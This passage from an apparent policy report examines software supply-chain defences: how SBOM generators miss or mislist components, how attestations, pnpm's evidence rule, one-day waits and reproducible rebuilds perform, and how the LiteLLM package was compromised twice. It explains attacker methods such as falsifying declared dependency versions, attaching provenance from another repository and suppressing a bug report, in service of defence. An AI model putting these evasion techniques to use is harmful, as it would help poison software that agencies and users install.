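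Even when two generators find the same package, they may record its name or version differently. Python programmers install "opencv-python" but import it as "cv2". For the version of one JavaScript package, cdxgen gave a long code identifying a change in its source repository, Syft gave a web address, and Trivy gave 0.1.3. All three referred to the same software, but a vulnerability database might recognise only 0.1.3.

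Tool developers can fix some of these problems quickly. Prado and colleagues note that slightly older versions of Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs even for JavaScript projects with an npm lockfile, so the scores here may soon be out of date. Disagreements about scope will last longer, because someone has to decide what an SBOM is for before developers can correct the tools.

### Code that no package manager installed

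These three studies deal mainly with packages that a developer asked a package manager to fetch. Reichmann and colleagues tested other ways that outside code gets into a program. They wrote small packages that only print their own name and version, built them into test programs in six languages, and ran five SBOM generators with default settings. They therefore knew what each SBOM should list, without having to guess at the contents of real projects.

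The generators found most packages that came through a package manager, but none found code that the researchers had copied straight into a project. CISA now asks SBOM authors to track such copies as dependencies, which they would have to do by hand or with another tool. None of the generators detected calls to the system's standard C library from a program in another language. Only cdxgen and Syft detected a library that a compiler had merged into the finished program, and only in Java.

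Some generators can produce a more complete SBOM by installing a project or running its setup script. This is risky when the software may be malicious, since the script could attack the machine generating the SBOM. ORT's documentation warns about this, and cdxgen's running of project code led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An agency that wants the most complete list of an untrusted project's components should generate it on an isolated machine.

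### Compiled libraries in machine-learning packages

The generators' scores above largely leave out the compiled libraries inside Python wheels. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each Python project to see what it contained, but the installer listed only the Python packages and not the libraries inside them, so a tool could have scored 100% without naming any bundled libraries.

Larson (2025), in *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, found bundled libraries in at least 212 of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. Only six of these included OpenBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, but users downloaded those six about 600 million times a month. The true number of packages with bundled libraries is higher, because Larson counted only those that used auditwheel, a common tool for copying libraries into wheels.

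These libraries have flaws like any others. Pillow, the image-handling package, contained a copy of libwebp with a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting and could reach through Pillow's functions. A user whose scanner listed only "Pillow" had no reason to connect it to the libwebp vulnerability.

The packaging rule PEP 770 lets authors declare bundled libraries inside the wheel. To test it, Larson rebuilt Pillow with a development version of auditwheel, which wrote an SBOM into the wheel. A scanner that had missed the bundled libraries then found all of them. This was a demonstration on one package by the rule's author, but it shows that the scanner had missed the libraries because it lacked information that the build tool could easily supply.

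Maturin is a tool that builds Python packages containing Rust code. According to its documentation page *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)*, a wheel can carry a list of its Rust dependencies, a list of the Linux packages that its bundled libraries came from, and any further SBOMs that the author adds. Developers who compiled a bundled library themselves would have no Linux package to list, so they would probably have to describe the library in an SBOM that they add.

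Adoption grew quickly from zero. Later in 2025, Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects on PyPI shipped such an SBOM. Even if all of them were among the 1,878 leading packages that Alexopoulos and colleagues found to bundle outside libraries, they would make up only about a sixth of that group. Larson doesn't mention PyTorch or NumPy, so the announcement doesn't show whether the packages central to most AI systems ship one. An agency can check a wheel by unzipping it and looking for a folder named "sboms".

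Automatic tools won't declare the bundled libraries in every package. Declaring them is optional, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only about half of the packages with outside libraries use auditwheel. Developers of the rest copy the files in with their own scripts, so they have to add the declaration themselves.

Until they do, a scanner has to identify the libraries by examining them. Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool for this, PyXSieve, and compared it with four existing methods. It works in two steps:

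1. Packaging tools change a library's labels but leave its working code alone. PyXSieve hashes that code and looks for the same hash in a database of past Linux packages. A match gives the exact Linux package and version, including any security fixes that the distributor added.
2. If nothing matches, PyXSieve assumes that someone compiled the library from its original source, and gets the version from the library itself, usually by calling a function that reports it.

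PyXSieve identified the origin of 216 of the 217 library files in a test set. It also found 99.5% of the known vulnerabilities that affected the files, with no false alarms. The four older methods each had a precision of at most 32.9%, meaning that more than two-thirds of their alerts were false. Many of these errors occurred because Linux distributors add security fixes without changing the upstream version number. Debian 9's version of the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, contains 25 such fixes.

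The researchers then searched the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages for ten known vulnerabilities in bundled libraries. They found 39 packages that contained a vulnerable copy and 312 more whose code could reach one through their dependencies. Maintainers have fixed 54 of the reported problems.

PyXSieve's second step would be a weak defence against sabotage because it relies on package maintainers not altering the source code of the libraries they compile. That assumption is reasonable for finding old flaws. But a library with a backdoor would also match no Linux package and could still carry an ordinary version number, in which case PyXSieve would list it as a normal copy of that version.

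### Hiding an old version

The SBOM generator errors described so far were accidental. Özkan, Zou and Singelée (2024), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, asked whether a malicious developer could cause them on purpose. Their attacker is a vendor's employee, or an intruder on an employee's computer, who can change the source code but doesn't write the SBOM. The attacker wants the product to contain an old library with a known flaw while the customer's SBOM shows a newer, safe version.

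This kind of sabotage is attractive because it needs no malware and looks like carelessness if anyone finds it. But an accurate SBOM could reveal it, since vulnerability databases already list the old version.

The researchers produced false SBOMs in six of the eight languages they studied, including Python, by altering the files that declare a project's dependencies. In one case, a generator listed version 1.13 of a C++ library called Poco when the project used version 1.9, which has a known flaw. The method failed only with the generators for Java's Maven and Rust's Cargo. Both tools fetch whatever version the developer declares, so a developer who falsely declared a safe version would install it.

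The researchers also examined four programs that customers use to check SBOMs against vulnerability databases (Dependency-Track, Grype, Bomber and cve-bin-tool). None required a signature, and none checked the hashes in the SBOM against anything. When the researchers edited the version numbers in a finished SBOM, the programs reported vulnerabilities for the edited versions.

As a remedy, Özkan and colleagues propose comparing the hash of each library with the one its registry publishes for the stated version. If the SBOM lists Poco 1.13 but the file's hash differs from the published hash of 1.13, something is wrong. They built a working version for Python, but it requires the vendor to keep every wheel, because the hash on PyPI is for the original wheel, which Python's installer normally unpacks and throws away.

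Such checks have become somewhat easier since 2024. CISA's 2026 minimum elements include component hashes and a signature on the SBOM. In Prado and colleagues' tests, cdxgen supplied hashes for 98% of components in both JavaScript and Rust, but Syft and Trivy supplied none. The tests measured only whether the hash field was filled, not whether the hash was correct. Wang and colleagues found cases in which two generators gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same file, so a mismatch doesn't always mean tampering. The recipient's software also still has to compare the hashes, which none of the four programs did in 2024.

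The registry check cannot detect a malicious release uploaded through a stolen publishing account. If an attacker uploads a malicious examplelib 2.4.1 to PyPI, PyPI publishes that file's hash, and the vendor's copy will match it.

### Signing a false list

Signing the SBOM would stop someone from editing it on its way to the customer, provided that the customer checks the signature. It would not stop Özkan and colleagues' attacker, who acts earlier. Suppose a developer at the letter-sorting company has hidden an old version of Poco. The events might go like this:

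1. The developer changes the dependency files so that they show Poco 1.13.
2. The company's release team runs a generator, which copies the false version into the SBOM.
3. The release team signs the SBOM in good faith.
4. The agency checks the signature, which is valid, and compares the list with a vulnerability database, which has no warning about Poco 1.13.

The signature confirms that the agency holds exactly the list that the company issued, but it covers only the bytes of the SBOM and doesn't connect them to the program that the SBOM describes. A component hash does, but only for someone who has the component and a trustworthy hash to compare it with.

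Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* that vendors may also have business reasons to falsify their own SBOMs, by leaving out a vulnerability, changing a version number or giving different customers different lists. Their system, Petra, lets vendors encrypt confidential parts of an SBOM while customers can still confirm that nobody has altered it. They regard this as a foundation, and write that checking whether an SBOM is complete and accurate is considerably harder because it requires comparing the list with other information about the software.

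An agency can check a vendor's SBOM most directly by having its own staff or an outside auditor examine the finished product and make a second list. The low agreement between generators makes differences between the lists hard to interpret. If two tools, both used honestly, share only a tenth of their entries, a missing component is weak evidence of dishonesty, because the vendor can plausibly blame the tool. The check would work better if the contract named the generator, its version and its settings, so that the agency could repeat the vendor's scan and investigate any remaining differences.

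### Malware counts as a correct entry

These results don't show how accurate the SBOMs in a government's files are, because most come from popular open-source projects on GitHub, whose source code the researchers could scan. Government vendors' SBOMs may be more accurate, because vendors know their products and can generate an SBOM during the build or correct it by hand. They may also be less accurate, because outsiders can't see the code and point out mistakes.

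None of the experiments tests whether an SBOM reveals malicious code, and better scores would not make a generator better at revealing it. Suppose examplelib 2.4.1 contains a password stealer. A generator that lists "examplelib 2.4.1" has made a correct entry, which raises its precision and recall, even though the component is malware. The entry's hash, supplier and licence can all be correct too. A generator with 100% precision and recall would list all 200 components of the agency's letter-sorting service, but nothing in the list would distinguish examplelib from the other 199.

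## What public registries show about provenance in use

Most packages on public registries have no attestation, and a missing one rarely exposes an attack. Among 41 past malicious releases, a rule that checks for missing evidence would have flagged 17, while a strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36. Rebuilding a package from its source is a stronger test, but outsiders can't complete the rebuild for most PyPI packages, usually for innocent reasons.

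### How many packages have attestations

Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest version of each package on four registries (npm, PyPI, crates.io for Rust and RubyGems for Ruby). Depending on the registry, between 2.0% and 6.6% had an attestation. This slightly overstates the use of attestations, because crates.io doesn't issue them and the researchers counted its records of trusted publishing instead.

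Other counts are much higher:

| Basis of the count | Share with an attestation |
|---|---|
| All packages on the four registries, latest version only | 2.0–6.6% |
| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases, any recent version | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases, any recent version | 51.4% |

The second figure is from PyPI (2025). The last two are from Santos-Grueiro, whose PyPI samples gave similar results (about 20–32% for random packages and 40–53% for popular ones).

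The gap is mostly due to sampling. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one of the samples, half of the popular candidates met this condition but only 13.7% of the random ones did, so the random group leaves out about six of every seven packages. Many of those are old projects that nobody updates. A package last released in 2021 can't have an attestation, because neither npm nor PyPI offered them then.

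Suppose a registry has 1,000 packages, 100 of them active and 900 dormant, and that only 40 packages, all active, have attestations. Attestations then cover 4% of all packages but 40% of active ones. If those 40 release twice as often as the other 60 active packages, they account for about 57% of new uploads.

Busy projects also benefit more from automation. PyPI creates attestations by default when a project uses trusted publishing with the standard upload tool for GitHub's build service, so developers may get attestations without asking for them. PyPI (2024) had already received more than 20,000 attestations when it announced the feature. But a forum post from the time, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, counted only 20 of the top 360 packages using it. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing.

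The right denominator for an agency is its own list of components. An AI service uses many popular, active packages, so the higher figures are probably more accurate for the packages its developers chose. They are less likely to hold for the small, finished packages among its transitive dependencies.

### The packages in an AI stack

PyPI's pages for individual packages show how uneven the coverage is, even among software that many AI services share.

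| Package | What it does | Release | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Trains and runs neural networks | 2.15.0 | None, on 28 files |
| vLLM | Serves language models to users | 0.29.0 | None, on 3 files |
| Transformers | Loads and runs published models | 5.8.0 | On both files |
| cuda-core | Connects Python to Nvidia's GPU software | 1.3.0 | Yes |

In November 2026, PyPI's pages for PyTorch and vLLM showed no provenance. Neither project had used trusted publishing for the release, so somebody at each one still keeps a long-lived upload credential. PyPI's cuda-core page, from August, shows both trusted publishing and provenance.

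PyTorch 2.15.0 has no provenance, so an agency that refused every package without it would have to do without PyTorch or make an exception. With an exception in place, missing provenance would no longer be a warning sign. If an attacker stole PyTorch's upload credential and published a malicious version 2.15.1, its page would look just like the page for 2.15.0.

Transformers, from the AI company Hugging Face, has better records. PyPI lists its source repository, release script, commit and tag. These details come from a publish attestation, which PyPI defines as a trusted publisher's statement that it intended to publish the file. The body of the statement is empty. *Attestation internals*, from PyPA, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, adds that the script that publishes a file need not be the one that built it. An agency can therefore learn who released Transformers and from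 which commit, but not for certain how the file was built.

### When evidence disappears

If a package's earlier releases had provenance and a new one doesn't, someone might have uploaded it with a stolen password, skipping the build pipeline that generates provenance. If the package never had provenance, a user can't infer anything from its absence.

In version 10 of pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, an optional rule refuses any release that ranks below the package's highest-ranked earlier release. Releases from a trusted publisher rank highest, followed by those with only provenance, then those with neither. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on.

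Honest developers also sometimes stop providing evidence for their releases. Among 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had ever had provenance or an attestation on a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without it. To measure how often this blocks users' installs, Santos-Grueiro turned the rule on in September 2026 and tried to install the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages (1.6%) and 76 of 997 updated very recently (7.6%). The second group came from less than a day of publishing, so its rate could be unusual, but a new sample a week later gave 9.2%.

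In 83 of the 92 failures, pnpm rejected a dependency, not the package the user had asked for. Only 34 releases caused all 92, and one of them, semver 6.3.1, caused 29. Users download semver about a billion times a week. In June 2023, its developers published version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a vulnerability. A month later, a maintainer backported the fix by hand to the older 6.x line, for people who hadn't moved to version 7. Because pnpm orders releases by date, it compares 6.3.1 with 7.5.2, finds weaker evidence, warns of a "possible package takeover" and blocks the security fix.

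Developers can avoid this if they publish backports through their pipeline too. In April 2026, the uuid package's developers backported a fix to three older release lines, publishing two through the pipeline and one by hand. The rule blocked only the one published by hand. They released it again through the pipeline five days later, and pnpm accepted it.

Changing the rule is harder. If pnpm compared each release only with others on the same release line, it would accept semver 6.3.1, but it would also accept some attacks, because attackers publish on older lines too. A better option is to skip the check for releases older than a set age, which pnpm already allows. With a limit of 30 days, none of the popular installs failed, and failures in the recently updated group fell from 77 to 19. However, malware that nobody finds for 30 days also becomes exempt from the check.

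Many users make exceptions by hand. More than a third of the 4,516 repositories exempted at least one release, and 290 exempted whole packages. Somebody has presumably looked at a release that is exempted individually, but exempting a whole package also lets in future releases, including any that an attacker publishes under its name.

### What the rule would have caught

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, with 41 malicious releases in total between 2018 and 2026. The registries had deleted the files, so Santos-Grueiro worked from security advisories and the developers' reports of the attacks, and assumed that the malicious releases had no provenance.

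The rule flagged 17 of the 41, all from five attacks on packages that already had evidence. The packages in the other seven attacks had no earlier evidence to compare. Santos-Grueiro tested an equivalent rule on the two PyPI attacks. Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, already had attestations, and the rule flagged both uploads that the attacker made with a stolen token. LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, had no attestations before its attack, so the rule flagged nothing.

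As noted earlier, the attackers could have got 15 of these 17 past the rule by adding evidence. How they could have done it depended on what the package already had:

- Thirteen releases followed versions that had provenance but no trusted publisher. The attacker could have built the malicious file in a repository of their own and attached that repository's genuine provenance.
- Two releases, from the axios attack, followed a version from a trusted publisher. The attacker had taken over the maintainer's account and could have registered a different pipeline.

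If these attackers had taken the trouble, the rule would have flagged only two of the 41 releases.

Twelve well-documented attacks may not be typical, so Santos-Grueiro also went through every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and found attacks on 1,654 established packages. Before the attack, 289 of these packages (17.5%) had a release with provenance or a trusted publisher. The rule could not have raised an alarm for the other 82.5%.

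The 17.5% figure is uncertain because many of the cases come from worms that spread from one package to the next. Two waves of these worms accounted for about half of the 289 packages, and without them the share falls to 9.3%. Santos-Grueiro puts the plausible range at 6.5% to 43.9%. The census also includes 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the project's own trusted publisher, and the rule flags none of them.

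These figures have different denominators, so combining them into a single detection rate would be a mistake. The 1.6% and 7.6% are shares of attempted installs, the 17.5% is a share of attacked packages, and the 17 of 41 is a share of releases in attacks that Santos-Grueiro picked because good records existed.

Registries could do more than installers here. On npm and crates.io, a project can already refuse all uploads made with a stored token, so that only its pipeline or a logged-in maintainer can publish. This setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases for which the attacker had only a stolen token, but not the other 21, for which the attacker controlled an account.

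### Waiting a day

Having installers reject any release less than a day old is a much simpler rule, and it does better on the same 41 releases. It blocks 36 of them, whatever evidence they have. A seven-day wait blocks 40, and nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining one.

The wait works because people usually find this kind of malware quickly. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the true median may have been shorter because many of the removal times are upper bounds. In the larger census, 76% of malicious versions had a public advisory within a day. Registries have also become quick to remove malware. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times don't include how long the malware was online before someone reported it.

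The evidence rule flags all five releases that outlasted the one-day wait, so the two rules together would have kept out all 41, again assuming that the attackers add no evidence. For a user who already waits a day, the evidence rule helps only against malware that survives the first day and comes from an attacker who neglects to add evidence.

A waiting period delays urgent fixes, such as the one for Log4j, so an agency needs a way to let a particular fix through early. It also works only if someone else examines the package in the meantime. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months, so no practical delay would have kept it out.

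pnpm's default one-day wait has exceptions, but since version 11.1.3, users who set the length themselves get a strict wait. The age limit on the evidence rule also needs to be longer than the wait. Otherwise, pnpm checks evidence only for packages that the user has exempted from waiting, as happened in 157 of the 588 repositories that set both.

### Rebuilding a package

An agency that delays relies on other people for detection, and one that checks provenance has to trust whoever runs the build service. An agency can check a file itself by repeating the build and comparing the results, as SolarWinds now does with its own software.

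To rebuild a package, an outsider has to know exactly which source, tools and instructions were used. Solarin and colleagues therefore call a reproducible build *verifiable* only if an outsider can work these out from public information. Linux distributions such as Debian run the builds themselves and keep these details. On npm or PyPI, developers build wherever they like and upload the result.

Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest version of 34,005 packages without human help:

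1. They looked for the source commit. If there was an attestation, they took the commit from it. Otherwise they searched for a tag matching the version number, then for a commit near the upload date that mentioned the version.
2. They built the package with the language's standard commands, using whatever tools and versions the project's files named.
3. They compared the result with the published file. They counted it as verified if the two were identical, if only the packing of the archive differed (such as timestamps), or if the only other differences were in a fixed list of files and fields that shouldn't affect how the program runs.

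The following results are for packages without attestations, which are the great majority on every registry. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Verified, of those completed | Verified, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The often-quoted range of 53% to 87% comes from the middle column, which excludes packages that the researchers couldn't build. Even the last column is too favourable, because they tried only packages that link to a public source repository, and between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, have no valid link. However, the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds on what a more capable rebuilder could verify.

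The third level of matching also leaves a small gap, because its list of harmless files includes Python files named "_version.py", which a build tool generates to hold the version number. Python can run these like any other code, so an attacker who knew the list might be able to hide malicious code in them. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that a match at this level does not prove the differences are safe. An agency could close the gap by requiring one of the first two levels for its most sensitive systems.

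### Why honest packages fail

Most failures came from missing information. Randomness in the build, the traditional worry with reproducible builds, was a minor problem. When the researchers built each package twice, the two builds were identical for at least 93% of packages on every registry.

Some rebuilds failed before the comparison stage. Across all 9,000 PyPI packages in the study, with and without attestations, 13.4% failed because the researchers couldn't find the source and 11.2% because the build broke. On npm, broken builds were the more common cause, at 20.4%.

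To explain the mismatches, the researchers examined 134 packages whose rebuilt file was not identical to the published one. Three causes accounted for 61% of what they found:

- **Different tool versions.** The developers of a Python package called tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of the compiler Cython. By the time of the rebuild, the installer picked 3.2.6, which generated different code. The project's files didn't name a version.
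- **Source changes during the release.** Some pipelines edit the source, for example to fill in the version number, before they build it.
- **Extra files from the pipeline.** One npm package's release script ran two additional commands, and the files they produced appeared only in the published package.

The researchers listed 14 kinds of cause for mismatches, and none was sabotage. A mismatch, like missing provenance, is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A match is far more informative because, apart from the small gap described above, an attacker can't produce one after adding a password stealer to the file but not to the source.

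Provenance itself helped only a little. Packages with attestations did much better overall. On PyPI, about three-quarters of them passed, against a third of the others. But when the researchers ignored the attestations on these packages and searched for the source as they would for any other, the PyPI result fell by only 3.6 percentage points. On the other registries, the difference was at most 1.5 points. Projects that adopt attestations seem to have tidy releases anyway. Provenance can also name the wrong commit, because some release tools change the source and commit the change after the run has started, while the record keeps the commit that triggered the run.

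The researchers reran the projects' own release scripts for 210 packages, which improved the result for five. Even packages that were trivial to rebuild in the normal way failed about nine times in ten with this method, so rebuilders need a record of the tools and versions more than they need the script.

For AI software, the main obstacle is compiled code. Python packages with compiled parts passed far less often than packages written only in Python, because the compiled result depends on the compiler, its settings and the machine. Outsiders cannot rebuild some components at all. PyPI offers *nvidia-cudnn-cu13*, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, only as finished files of 400 to 600 megabytes, and Nvidia keeps the source closed.

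### Rebuilders run by a state

Google runs OSS Rebuild, a public service that rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io and publishes signed statements about those it reproduces. Its staff step in when automation fails. Solarin and colleagues compared it with their own system on 600 packages. Theirs verified 331 and Google's 158, although Google's did better on the npm packages it officially covers. They ran Google's tool themselves and may have missed settings that would have helped it. Neither system could verify 71 of the 100 popular PyPI packages in the test that Google doesn't cover.

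A government could do better on the packages it cares about, because it doesn't have to cover a whole registry. Engineers could automatically rebuild the letter-sorting service's 200 components, then write instructions by hand for the ones that fail. They could start each rebuild when a new version appears and finish it during the one-day wait. One national team could do this for every agency and publish signed results, so small agencies would only have to check the signature.

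Once the team has working instructions for examplelib, a later mismatch is a much better warning than it was in Solarin and colleagues' first attempts. If versions 2.3.9 and 2.4.0 matched and 2.4.1 doesn't, someone should investigate 2.4.1 before any agency installs it. This check uses the same idea as pnpm's rule, but an attacker with a stolen upload password can't get around it by attaching provenance from another repository. Changes to the developers' tools will still cause false alarms.

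Solarin and colleagues want build services to record tool versions and source changes automatically and include them in the package. Government agencies could use their contracts now to ask software vendors for the same kind of information, specifically the exact commit, the version of every build tool and the build commands. If a vendor refuses to hand over closed source code, an independent laboratory could rebuild the software under a confidentiality agreement.

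For open-source packages that are hard to match, the team could skip the comparison and install its own build. PyTorch is a reasonable candidate, since its developers estimate that a first build takes 30 to 60 minutes and at least 10 gigabytes of disk space, which is trivial for a government. The agency would no longer depend on PyTorch's upload credential, but it would have to test and maintain its own version, and it would still need Nvidia's closed libraries to use Nvidia's GPUs.

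All of this depends on the source code being free of malicious changes. If an attacker has committed a password stealer to examplelib's official repository, the government's team will build the same malicious file that was published and sign a statement that the two match. If the team installs its own build instead, that build will also contain the password stealer. A compromised build tool could have a similar effect, because the team's machine may download the same tool that the developers used.

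Somebody has to read the changes to the source to catch this attack. A successful rebuild makes the reading worthwhile, because reviewers then know that the code they read is the code the agency will run. But reading the changes to 200 components that are updated every few weeks is far more work than rebuilding them.

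## Attacks through stolen credentials and hostile maintainers

A developer found the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 because it crashed his computer, and an engineer found the xz backdoor of 2024 because his logins had become slow. No SBOM, provenance record or signature exposed either attack. In two other cases, the absence of such evidence would have been a warning, but few people installing the software were checking for it.

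### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Many organisations run it as a gateway that stores their access keys for all the models they pay for, so one compromised server can expose many accounts. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the package is downloaded about 3.4 million times a day.

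The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security. Developers use it to look for known vulnerabilities and to generate SBOMs, and it was one of the generators in the experiments described earlier. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that intruders abused one of Trivy's automated workflows to steal an access token. On 19 March the intruders published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

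Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains that the new version tag triggered Trivy's standard release process, which sent the malicious build to all the usual download sites. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* adds that the intruders used Trivy's own service account. A user who checked whether the file came from Trivy's official release process would have correctly found that it did.

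LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Its script always installed the newest version without checking the file against a known hash, so it fetched the malicious one. That copy of Trivy then stole the credentials it could reach, including LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. Snyk says the theft happened on GitHub's build service and BoostSecurity says it happened on CircleCI's, but both blame Trivy, as does PyPI (2026). On 24 March the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, both containing a program that steals passwords and keys. Three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

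An SBOM for LiteLLM would not have listed Trivy, because the scanner ran during the build and none of its code ended up in the package. If LiteLLM had used Trivy to write its SBOM, the scanner could have appeared only in CISA's new fields for the SBOM tool's name and version. SLSA provenance might have listed Trivy among the build tools, but didn't have to. LiteLLM now installs one fixed version of Trivy, so a new release can't enter the pipeline automatically.

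### What the records looked like on 24 March

Santos-Grueiro found that LiteLLM had no attestations before the attack, so nobody could have noticed a missing one. The project adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. It began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software) with version 1.83.0, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

According to Snyk, even the installer's strict hash-checking mode would have passed the malicious files. Users who had fixed the version number in advance were unaffected because they never requested the new release. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe for the same reason.

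Comparing the package with its source code would probably have exposed the attack. The attackers skipped LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded straight to PyPI, so their code was never in the main branch of the public repository. After the attack, LiteLLM's staff compared 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the matching commits and reported that all 40 were clean. A monitor that ran the same comparison on every new release could have flagged version 1.82.7 within minutes. It would have needed a way to find the right commit, but no attestations.

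If the agency's letter-sorting service had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 that morning, its SBOM would not have helped until PyPI published its advisory. Schaumann (2026) posted the advisory's full text to a security mailing list the next day, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. From then on, the agency could have searched its SBOMs for the two version numbers.

That search is useful because many people who ran LiteLLM had never chosen it. The developer who found the malware had LiteLLM only as a transitive dependency of a plug-in for his code editor. Snyk lists several AI projects, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, whose developers acted that day to exclude the malicious versions. An agency using one of these projects might have few ways other than a full SBOM to learn that it had LiteLLM.

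The SBOM of a finished product would still have missed some infected machines. Version 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, so it could infect a programmer's laptop or a build server that no product's SBOM describes. And if the vendor built the service at nine o'clock with 1.82.6 and rebuilt it at eleven with 1.82.8, the agency needs the SBOM from the second build. LiteLLM gave its users scripts that search build logs for the two versions, and Datadog told responders to check workstations and build jobs as well as servers.

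### Who noticed, and how fast

Callum McMahon, who works at the company FutureSearch, installed the plug-in and saw his computer run out of memory. Because of a mistake by the attackers, their malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on until the machine froze. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and opened a public report at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first malicious upload.

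The attackers tried to suppress the report. They posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, then closed the report using the stolen account of LiteLLM's maintainer. That account gave them some control over the place where users would look for a warning. Discussion moved to a second report and to other websites.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, say about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says at least two hours, and Snyk says about three. The 40-minute figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that PyPI blocked the package half an hour before McMahon's report. A strict one-day wait would have kept out both releases on any of these figures.

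Sonatype, which sells security software, also says its automated tools blocked the releases within seconds. That may well be true, since the malware was fairly crude. But the blocking protected only Sonatype's customers, and the company doesn't say how many harmless packages its tools also block. Everyone else had to wait for a person to notice, and might have waited much longer if the malware had worked as intended.

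### The second LiteLLM attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM added defences that included trusted publishing, a separate repository for releases and signatures on Docker images, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. On 21 October 2026 an attacker got past all of them. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0.

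Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct the events from inside the company:

1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file quickly but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Tokens from two engineers followed.
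3. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release pipeline fetch its source code from somewhere else. The attacker couldn't get the approvals it needed, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway.
4. The attacker started the release under one stolen identity and approved it under another. Approval normally required an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to allow more frequent releases.

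The third step was a real-world test of the two-person review that SLSA requires at Source Level 4. Review stopped an attacker who had several stolen identities, but not one who had an administrator's powers. SLSA's continuity rule addresses this weakness, because turning off the restrictions would have reset the repository's source level. But users would have benefited only if they had checked the level of LiteLLM's release repository, and most people would have looked at the main repository, which was untouched.

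The fake source was in the repository Berri-AI/litellm, while the real one is BerriAI/litellm. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that the signature and origin looked correct. Provenance that named only the release repository and its script would have matched a user's expectations. If the build platform had also recorded where the script fetched the code, the record would have included the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook but a program making an exact comparison would catch.

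Comparing the package with its source exposed the change again, though less clearly than it would have in March. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found one added line in the published source archive that was in no public commit. But the official tag for 1.107.0 pointed to a commit labelled version 1.108.0, and the archive matched a later commit better. The archive also differed from that later commit in four other files, all with an edit that also appears in legitimate LiteLLM releases. An automatic rebuild from the tag would therefore have flagged the compromised release, but it would probably have flagged legitimate ones too. Someone who already knew how LiteLLM releases usually differ from their source could have identified the added line.

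The security firm Upwind reported the attack first, according to Park. LiteLLM's staff learned of it about 80 minutes after the upload, and PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23 UTC, an hour and three-quarters after it appeared. The Docker images stayed up for another hour because the staff with access to them were asleep. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Park cautions that the count includes automated copying, so the number of infected machines is probably lower.

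Martin also reports that the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. An agency that learned of the attack when LiteLLM did would have had roughly three hours to find its copies and replace its keys. It could have done so with a searchable collection of SBOMs, but would almost certainly have been too late if it had to telephone its vendors.

In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived keys. The change wouldn't have altered the outcome in October, because the attacker didn't need to copy the key when the pipeline would sign whatever it built. An attack on TanStack in May, covered in the next section, also left malicious packages with valid evidence.

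### PyTorch's nightly builds

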